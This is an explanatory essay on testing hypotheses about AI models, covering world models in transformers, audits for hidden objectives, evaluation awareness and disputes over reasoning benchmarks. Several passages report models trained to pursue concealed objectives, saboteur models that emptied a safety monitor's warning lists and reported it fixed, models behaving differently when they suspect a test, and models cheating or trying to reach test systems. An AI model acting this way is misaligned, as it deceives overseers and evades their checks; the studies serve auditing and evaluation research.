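The networks did, however, tend to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves, which is roughly all a network needs to know about the board to predict a legal move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some tiles wrong, yet the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The difference between knowing the board and knowing only its legal moves matters for other tasks. Networks that scored better on the probe were also better at learning new facts about the board, such as which colour had more tiles.

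### The missing law of gravity

For orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities are continuous, so two solar systems almost never share the same state. Vafa and colleagues used a version of the probe that measures how similar a model's predictions are for two inputs, then compares the result with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

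They then tested for force directly by fine-tuning the transformer on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system and having it predict the rest. It did poorly. A basic method that received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar examples did well with the same share of the data. The comparison favors the basic method, which was given the masses and velocities, while the transformer had to infer them from the positions. But a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should be able to infer them.

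In a larger test covering 10,000 solar systems, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to look for the law behind the transformer's predicted forces. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions, but it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems when it was given the transformer's predictions. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance between the bodies.

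Symbolic regression always returns its best candidate, even when no simple formula fits, so the transformer may not have been computing the cosines of cosines in these formulas. It is safer to conclude that no single simple law connected its force predictions to mass and distance. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the transformer relied on different rules of thumb for different parts of the data.

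The result refutes the specific hypothesis that a model which predicts orbits this accurately will, after a few examples, predict forces in new cases as Newton's law would. This undermines the broad claim that excellent prediction is enough to show that a model has found the underlying law. It doesn't show that transformers can't find such laws, because the failure could have come from how this one received its data.

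### A reply from the same orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause and changed three things about the training, starting with the coordinates. Vafa's group had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. Before training, a model has no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that its internal codes for the bins only roughly preserved their order, so a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. A model that represents positions this poorly can hardly work out the distance between two bodies, which it needs to calculate gravity.

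More data would help, but not cheaply. On a simpler problem, predicting a wave in one dimension, Liu and colleagues measured how well the position could be read from the codes, using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit. The error followed the rule

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ is the number of bins. Under this rule, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem altogether.

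Vafa's group had found that bins worked better than ordinary numbers. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors building up. When a model predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own predictions as inputs, so a slight mistake early on can end with the planet falling into the sun or flying off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the model learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With a well-chosen amount of noise, models using ordinary numbers predicted orbits better than models using bins at every amount of data tested.

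These changes still didn't produce Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten the context, the number of past positions the model can use. In Newtonian mechanics, the last two positions are enough to find the next one, provided the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The last term is the effect of gravity. With a context of two positions, a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to match a known quantity) recovered the force almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. It recovered the dimensions of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. With a context of 100 positions, $R^2$ was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The same architecture, trained to predict the same orbits, came to resemble Newton's force-based account with the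 short context and Kepler's ellipse-based account with the long one.

This is good evidence that a transformer trained only to predict positions can form a representation of force, since one success is enough to show that something is possible. But Liu and colleagues used an easier problem than the original experiment did. Their data had a single planet circling a fixed star of constant mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original experiment, the masses varied and the model had to infer them from the motion. Liu and colleagues also had to know about Newton's law to choose a context of two, so the result is less encouraging for anyone hoping that a model will discover an unknown law.

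The reply also strengthens the original warning. The Kepler-like models, which had the longer context, predicted orbits more accurately because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between Liu's models by forecast accuracy would have rejected the Newtonian one.

The two studies used different tests, so they don't quite contradict each other. A linear probe finds information present in a model, while the inductive bias probe tests how the model extends a few examples to new cases. A model could encode information about the force without using it. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) found that training an orbit-predicting transformer to report angular momentum as well improved its forecasts. But across their experiments, a better physical readout or a better estimate of acceleration at one moment didn't automatically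 make long forecasts more reliable. To show that a model uses force, a tester could change the part of its internal activity that encodes force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

### What it means for a model to have an objective

A model's learned objective is the goal that best explains its behaviour after training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues use the working definition that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including ones that weren't in its training. Under this definition, a model can have several objectives, even conflicting ones. The developer need not have trained for an objective, and the model need not represent it internally.

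This definition depends mainly on how a model behaves in settings outside training. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in imitation of human judges. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and a chatbot trained with it starts adding chocolate to every recipe. The chatbot may have picked up a habit of adding chocolate, or it may have acquired the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, which Marks and colleagues call reward-model sycophancy. Both explanations predict chocolate in recipes, but only the second predicts that the chatbot will exploit other mistakes that reward models make once it learns of them, even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

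Marks and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, deliberately trained a model to have this objective. They invented 52 mistakes and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents, such as news stories and research abstracts, reporting that reward models make these mistakes. The mistakes included the liking for chocolate and a penalty for advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them and left the other five out of this training. The model didn't normally reveal its objective when asked.

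For each mistake, the researchers calculated the share of answers that exploited it, out of those that could have. This share rose during training for the 47 rewarded mistakes, as expected. It also rose substantially for the five held-back mistakes, even though exploiting them was never rewarded. Models trained without the fictional documents exploited mistakes much less, so information from the documents must have played a part.

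A further test used reward-model mistakes that did not appear in training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference among reward models, such as for text formatted as computer code. They then asked about a different article. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have no reason to answer in code format, but this one sometimes did. Because it might have followed any preference it read about, the researchers also ran versions in which the article described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The score was how much more often the model followed preferences attributed to reward models than those attributed to other groups. It was close to zero before the reward training and rose during it.

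### The blind auditing game

The researchers knew what the model had learned, so they could check whether other people would find out. They gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its training. Each team had two or three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the model's information about reward models and name more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

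| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Could only send prompts and read the answers | More than 70, without making it | Failed |

Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into "features", many of which people can interpret. The key discovery was that the training data contained documents about mistakes in reward models. These made up only one in 10,000 documents in the main collection the teams received, but once a team had found a few, it could soon list the rest of the mistakes. Team 4, which had no training data, found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It sometimes came close. For instance, the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy,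 but the team didn't work out whom the sycophancy was aimed at.

Team 4's failure wasn't inevitable. Team 3 used only prompts to get the model to mention an "Oxford study" of reward models, and the model would describe the mistakes in detail to anyone who asked about that study. But Team 4 had too many possible explanations to search. It couldn't rule out the most mundane one, that the developers had directly trained the model to behave oddly. Teams with the training data could check that it contained no examples of the poem habit.

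The times in the table are a poor guide to which tools work best. Teams 1 and 2 started as one team. One member, working from New York, found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the Californians were awake. The organisers then put that person and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1, and everyone else in Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore fast because the organisers formed the team around someone who had already succeeded. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) advises against drawing strong conclusions from the four teams' relative performance.

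The winning method also had a simpler alternative. The New York researcher had looked at which features became active when the model read a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Marks and colleagues later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, without using the audited model, and one of the incriminating documents came up 20th. The features worked in some cases where this kind of search failed, such as when the auditor had only a recipe with chocolate in it. Changing the features' strength also changed the model's behaviour, which suggests a causal link. For some mistakes, however, strengthening a feature made the behaviour less likely, and Marks and colleagues couldn't explain why.

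### Later audits

A single model from one company is a narrow basis for conclusions about auditing. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and published the result. Their model also learned to exploit the held-back mistakes, and did so more when trained on pairs of better and worse answers than when trained only to imitate the better ones. The two methods rewarded the same conduct but produced models that behaved differently on new cases, which is why testing on new cases is necessary.

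The Llama replication was harder to question than the original model. Marks's group had got around the original model's secrecy by having it continue a piece of text about "the assistant", and 11.4% of the continuations revealed information about the reward models' mistakes. The same technique revealed almost nothing when used on the replication, so an auditor who relied on it would have cleared the model. No outside teams audited the replication, so nobody knows whether they would have found the problem.

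Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs on its models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher then had two hours to read the results and decide which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, with over 97% confidence about each saboteur. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, so this is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the audit works on saboteurs of this kind.

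The sabotage was obvious. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for and reported that the service was fixed. Even so, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had flagged the sabotage in individual conversations but missed it when it averaged and summarised the results. This can happen when sabotage is rare. Suppose that 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1. The average is 1.09, close to a clean model's, although those 20 conversations may contain proof. The researcher succeeded by going straight to the highest-scoring conversations.

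The harmless models made the task harder because both misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores if compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. In other ways the task was easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model would be much harder to catch if it quietly did slightly worse work or behaved well whenever it recognised a test. No single conversation with a model that merely underperforms would look suspicious, so an auditor would have to compare its average results with what it could do when trying. The researchers' automated agent was not good at that kind of investigation.

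In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger sample of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering only Anthropic's researchers. They had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write a variety of opening passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

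Some tools that produced good evidence didn't help the agent. In one case, the audited model cheated on programming tests and a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Another tool altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often reported faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

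AuditBench's criterion for success is more lenient than a real audit's. The agent could submit ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right, whereas a company with ten theories about its model would still have to find out which to believe. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure statistical power, the chance of detecting a problem that exists. They don't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a clean model. The saboteur audit included only two clean models.

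### Planted and natural objectives

In all of these audits, researchers had planted what the auditors were looking for, and an objective that arises by accident might be harder to find. In the blind game, documents in the training data explicitly stated the information behind the model's behaviour, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that real training data may not contain such documents. Planting an objective also usually means training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear traces in its internal activity.

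AuditBench provides some support for this worry. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. But the groups may also have differed in how strongly they showed the behaviour, and stronger behaviour is easier to spot.

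In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in by seven methods, adjusting the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. Even so, when they applied four tools that read a model's internal activity, how easily the tools revealed a quirk varied greatly with the training method. One method mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural quirk would arise. The resulting models were often among the hardest to read, though models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were usually even harder.

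There is also evidence that planting a behaviour can make it *harder* to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models from the same project and found that some had lost general abilities in the process. One tool, which translates a network's intermediate activity into words, tended to do better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). In another collection, the planted models had been reduced to answering yes or no, so they couldn't explain their decisions. A naturally flawed model from a leading company could presumably still hold a conversation.

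An audit could therefore do better or worse on natural models than it does on planted ones. The studies by Szablewski's and Wang's groups also used models with only one or two billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems, and the effects may differ at larger sizes. For now, planted models are most useful for exposing weaknesses in a method. If an automated auditor misses sabotage by two models that did not conceal it, its owner has a reason not to rely on the auditor alone, however natural objectives behave.

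### Several objectives, one behaviour

Even a complete record of a model's behaviour fits more than one objective. Sometimes the difference is harmless, because a model trying to maximise its score would make the same choices everywhere as one trying to maximise twice its score. The difference matters when two objectives have led to the same choices in every test so far but would lead to different choices in some important situation.

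All 52 behaviours in the blind game appear in the same set of fictional documents, many of which refer to the same "Oxford study". A model that had learned to do whatever that study describes would exploit the five held-back mistakes just as readily as one with a general tendency to please reward models. In its summary of the game, Anthropic is therefore too quick to conclude that researchers can be confident about why the model exploited those mistakes. It bases that conclusion on the claim that nothing links the behaviours except the model's information that reward models like them.

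The test with news articles addresses this rival explanation because the mistakes in the articles were new. The comparison with mathematicians and academic reviewers addresses another, that the model copies any preference it reads about. Neither test rules out a third, that the model may take on whatever traits it reads about in connection with AI. That tendency would lead the model to adopt a preference from an article about reward models and code formatting, but not from an article about mathematicians.

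A tester could separate these two hypotheses by setting up a case where they predict different behaviour. The article might report that AI assistants everywhere have started using code formatting, and that reward models give lower scores for it. A model that aims to do what reward models score highly should avoid the formatting, while one that imitates other AI systems should use it. The tester could also tell the model that its training is over and that no reward model will score its answers again. If the odd behaviour then stopped, the model might have been seeking high scores for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

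Evidence from inside the model can help when behavioural tests can't settle what it has learned. In the Llama replication, the researchers found a single feature that was active on the fictional documents and when the model exploited several unrelated mistakes, such as by recommending films or quoting the populations of countries. A shared cause would explain this better than a collection of separate habits. However, the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama model, so it does not clearly indicate an objective. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they found it.

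The inductive bias probe has a similar limit. Vafa and colleagues point out that a tester must propose a world model before testing for it, so someone who didn't know Newton's law could not have tested for it. An auditor likewise has to think of an objective before designing a test that could rule it out. Team 4 spent more than 70 hours on a model even though its objective can be stated in one sentence.

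Someone can always invent another objective that fits the results and predicts different behavior only in untested cases. Testers can't rule out all of these, but they can start with the ones that matter to the decision they face. For example, a company about to let a model manage its servers should list the objectives that would make the model behave differently on those servers, then look for safe test cases where those objectives also lead to different behavior. It can leave other objectives for later.

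## The evaluation protocol as part of the hypothesis

Two people testing whether a model declines questions when it is unsure could get different results from the same model because they chose different questions, worded the prompt differently or disagreed about what counts as declining. So a hypothesis about a model makes no definite prediction until someone specifies an evaluation protocol. Each part of the protocol adds an auxiliary assumption. The table lists these assumptions for a version of the invented physics test, in which the model was expected to solve at least 80 of 100 new problems but solved 55.

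| Part | Choice in the physics test | Auxiliary assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 new problems | The model has not seen them, each has a solution, and they are about as hard as the old ones. |
| Prompt | A request to solve the problem and state the answer | Another reasonable wording would give about the same score. |
| Tools | A calculator | The claim is about a model with a calculator. |
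| Output budget | 10,000 tokens per problem | The model has room to finish. |
| Sampling | One attempt each, at the usual settings | Users get the same. |
| Scorer | A program that compares answers with a key | The key is right, and the program recognises a right answer in any format. |
| Averaging | The share correct over all problems | No group of problems matters more than its share of the total. |

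If any of these assumptions is false, the score of 55 may be poor evidence of how well the model understands physics. Testers can check most of the assumptions directly.

### Checking the items, the scorer and the effort

A model that saw the questions during training may remember the answers, a problem called contamination. One check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, makes a rough version of this comparison using AIME, a mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 questions were a little easier, but the models did worse. Contamination would explain this difference, because the 2024 questions had been on the web for longer. The evidence is only suggestive, since each year has 30 questions and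 different people sat the two exams.

A statistical test can check for memorised questions without requiring new ones. Many benchmark files list their questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can compare the published order with 99 random shuffles. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. The test detects copies of the whole file, but it misses questions that entered the training data individually or as paraphrases.

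A model with web access can also come across the answers during the test. The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find obscure information online, and its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and software forums. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. New questions would not have helped for long, so testers also need to read the logs of what the model looked up.

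The simplest check on a scorer is to give it answers whose grades are already known, including correct answers in odd formats. Evaluators should also confirm that every item has a solution, because an impossible item looks the same as a hard one in the results. The UK's AI Security Institute once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model lacked the skill to solve the test.

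Low scores can also mean that the tester did too little to draw out an ability, which testers call eliciting it. To address this, testers usually keep improving the prompt, the tools and the output budget on practice items until the score stops rising. A plateau is evidence that the ability is missing, though a new technique might still raise the score.

Small samples give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle could still have a true success rate as high as 11%, at the same 95% confidence used for the coding assistant's deletions. If it fails ten out of ten attempts, the rate could be as high as 26%.

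### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This would do no harm if the model still behaved as it would have otherwise, a distinction cheema (2026) insists on in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In its own audit, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

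A tester can estimate the effect by running the same task with and without a sentence about testing. Another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), tried this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

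Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six succeeded less often in the tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for did matter. Naming the right objective moved their success rate in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the extra line also described what the benchmark measured.

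If a model already suspects a test nearly every time, adding a sentence about testing gives it no new information. Its behaviour will then be the same with or without the sentence, even if suspicion has a large effect. Comparing the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use avoids this problem, provided that the decisions are equally hard in both.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

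A 2025 disagreement about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, involved nearly every part of the protocol. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A tester can therefore lengthen the solution by adding disks, without changing the rules.

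Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, for the complete list of moves. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, generally with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal, even a long one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, or around move 50 according to another passage.

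Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Three other puzzles gave similar results, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning tasks.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the protocol on three grounds. First, models sometimes broke off a long list of moves and wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Second, Lawsen argued that listing moves tests whether a model will write a long answer more than whether it can reason. When asked instead for a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, four models succeeded with "very high accuracy", in under 5,000 tokens. The third objection concerned River Crossing, another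 of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had counted those cases as failures.

The reply credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors and not a real rebuttal. Researchers have nonetheless treated it as one side of the debate. Some of its arguments may still be sound, so each has to be checked separately.

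The argument about length depended on an error. The first version assumed that a model writes out its whole list again after every move. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves and reach the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. At about ten tokens a move, the list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit, and a model should have room for 12 disks. Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. The program test was also weak. Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure, and the program is in many textbooks, so a model could have recalled it.

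The point about River Crossing was correct. In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, but said only that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at that size, not that it had no solution. They added that most models failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that a model that goes wrong at move 40 hasn't run out of space.

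They also ran two new experiments. In one, they set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose its most probable token, to test whether unlucky random draws were spoiling long answers. The model then collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of attempts with random draws. Bad luck in sampling was therefore not the main cause of the failures, though a model can also make mistakes when its most probable move is wrong.

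The other experiment supplied a method for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again it didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues describe this as a test of merely following steps. But the method was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find its own way past dead ends. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence of how well the model follows steps, because that method gives every move.

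### Follow-ups that changed one thing

If output length is the problem, asking for a few moves at a time should solve it. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for the next few moves, repeating this until it finished or made a mistake. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This counts against the argument about length, but the change also made the task harder in one way, because the model had to work out where it was in the plan from the position alone. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

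The same researchers retested River Crossing using only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini solved cases with as many as 100 pairs and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair case is easier than its size suggests. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves everyone in 197 crossings without separating a pair. Gemini's success shows that a model can write almost 200 correct moves in a row, so length alone doesn't cause failure, but it is weak evidence about planning.

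*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail because they lose track of the disks. The models moved one disk at a time through a software tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. They collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once, and they tended to get stuck in loops. However, the models had no reasoning mode and each result came from a single run, so the experiment doesn't directly test Apple's claim. The whole-list runs are more useful, because no model ran out of space with up to eight disks and a limit of only 30,000 tokens.

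| Explanation for the collapse | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The answer hit the token limit. | Correct moves until the list breaks off, and no trouble below about 12 disks | Wrong moves at around move 40, with eight disks |
| The model stopped early to save space. | Short but legal lists, and success when asked for a few moves at a time | Gemini still failed at about eight disks |
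| Random draws spoiled long answers. | A later collapse without random draws | A slightly earlier collapse |
| The model lost track of the disks. | Success when a tool reports each position | An earlier collapse, in models without a reasoning mode |
| The model didn't know the method. | No working program, and a benefit from seeing the method | Working programs, and no benefit |
| The model knew the method but couldn't carry it out reliably. | Working programs, but failures on long lists even with the method supplied | Both |

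A small, steady error rate per move could also produce something that looks much like a collapse on a chart, but it doesn't quite fit the figures. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would complete 31 moves 73% of the time but 255 moves only 8% of the time. If half of the attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 40 at a steady rate, the same rate would give about 58% success on the 31 moves for five disks, where Claude was nearly perfect. So the early moves seem to get harder as the puzzle grows.

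The evidence best supports the view that these models had learned the method but couldn't carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. This is a much narrower claim than saying that they fail at reasoning in general. None of the four papers tested people on the task, and many people who understand the puzzle would probably make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without a board.

It also leaves open whether the claim should be about the model or the system around it. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks why we should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT can write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand because software could do them. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different hypotheses. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan also points out that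 researchers had for years published both evidence of such limits and evidence that the limits mattered less in practice, so one more paper shouldn't change anyone's views very much.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the threshold of seven or eight disks can't tell us what current models can do. But it can be used to test the possible "fundamental barriers" in current approaches that Shojaee and colleagues described. If those barriers exist, later reasoning models should collapse at similar sizes under the same protocol. A 2026 model that reliably listed all 1,023 moves for ten disks, without tools, would be evidence against them.

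### Audits that fail without warning

The impossible puzzles were found because an outsider checked them. Researchers also audit benchmarks more systematically, by altering the questions and seeing how the scores change. Scores should change little if only the format or wording is altered, but a lot if the alteration affects what the benchmark is meant to measure. But the audit is also software with a protocol. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the faults in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, run on two small open models with 200 questions per benchmark.

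| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Effect on the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that never arrive | The scorer used a separate piece of code that ignored the new answer labels. | The model seemed unaffected by the change. |
| Faulty answer extraction | The software could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. | The model seemed sensitive to format, when the software was. |
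| Unfaithful scoring | An answer key marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as correct. | A score of 99% looked like fairness but meant a strong preference for stereotypes. |
| Broken pairing | The statistics treated each question and its altered version as unrelated. | The margins of error were wrong. |
| Mismatched measure | One benchmark was built so that a fair model would *not* react to a change of social group. | Fairness looked like a defect in the benchmark. |

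One scoring fault appeared while Li and colleagues were repairing another problem. Their measure divides the effect of meaningful changes by the effect of harmless ones:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{attr}}|}{\max(|\Delta_{\text{fmt}}|,\ |\Delta_{\text{sem}}|,\ 0.01)}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{attr}}$ is the average change in score when the subject of the question changes, and $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$ are the changes for format and wording. A new scorer for toxic language used only the model's 50 most probable next tokens. The two answers it needed were usually not among them, so it gave its default answer almost every time. The harmless changes then had an effect of exactly zero and the meaningful ones an effect of 0.2, which makes the ratio 20. The benchmark would have looked excellent. Li and colleagues found the fault only by reading the raw probabilities.

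They propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it:

1. The altered text reaches the scorer, and the scorer can read at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's original score is clearly better than guessing.
3. The harmless changes have some measurable effect, so that the ratio isn't a division by almost nothing.
4. The statistics keep each question paired with its altered versions.
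5. The report states whether a good model should react to the meaningful change or ignore it.
6. Every repair comes with a test that would have caught the original fault, and someone inspects the scorer's output afterwards.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark earned the top grade, "confirmatory". Three were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check and two were "exploratory". No combination could have earned the top grade, because the rules require all six checks and the last two were only proposals at the time, so the lack of top grades is not a verdict on the benchmarks. The study covers one team's software, so it is better evidence that such faults occur than of how common they are.

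Similar faults can occur while a model is still in training. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for a failure during which every measurement in use looks normal. One example is a fault in TRL, a widely used free library for training language models. Under one setting, a correction used the average ratio over the whole text instead of a separate ratio for each token. Two tokens with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 would both have got 1, which would have left them uncorrected. Training appeared to go well, with error falling and rewards rising. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification, and Bajaj says nobody knows how many training runs it affected.

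Bajaj also collected 36 public incidents and classed 53% of them as silent. This figure probably doesn't reflect the true share, because a silent failure enters such a collection only after someone has discovered it.

### When blaming the protocol is fair

A test can go wrong in so many ways that anyone who dislikes a result can find something to blame. Popper's rule for rescuing a theory helps to identify which objections are fair. Lawsen's complaint about output length was fair because it implied that models would succeed if testers changed one specific part of the protocol. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues changed it, and Gemini still failed. The complaint about River Crossing was also fair, and it was correct. But if someone now says that Gemini failed because it *expected* a long task, and would say the same after any further test, no test can refute their claim that models can reason.

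Sceptics can also make untestable claims. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models fail at small River Crossing puzzles because few examples exist on the web. Su and colleagues hold that a model follows one fixed pattern, which succeeds when it happens to match the solution. Both ideas are plausible. But a sceptic who attributes every success to memory and every failure to a lack of reasoning has made a claim that no result could refute, just like "it only predicts text".

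Testers can guard against excuses on both sides by registering the protocol, or publishing a dated plan before they see any results. The plan fixes every part of the protocol, the rules for excluding answers, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Without it, a tester can try several prompts and scorers and report the most striking result. If each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

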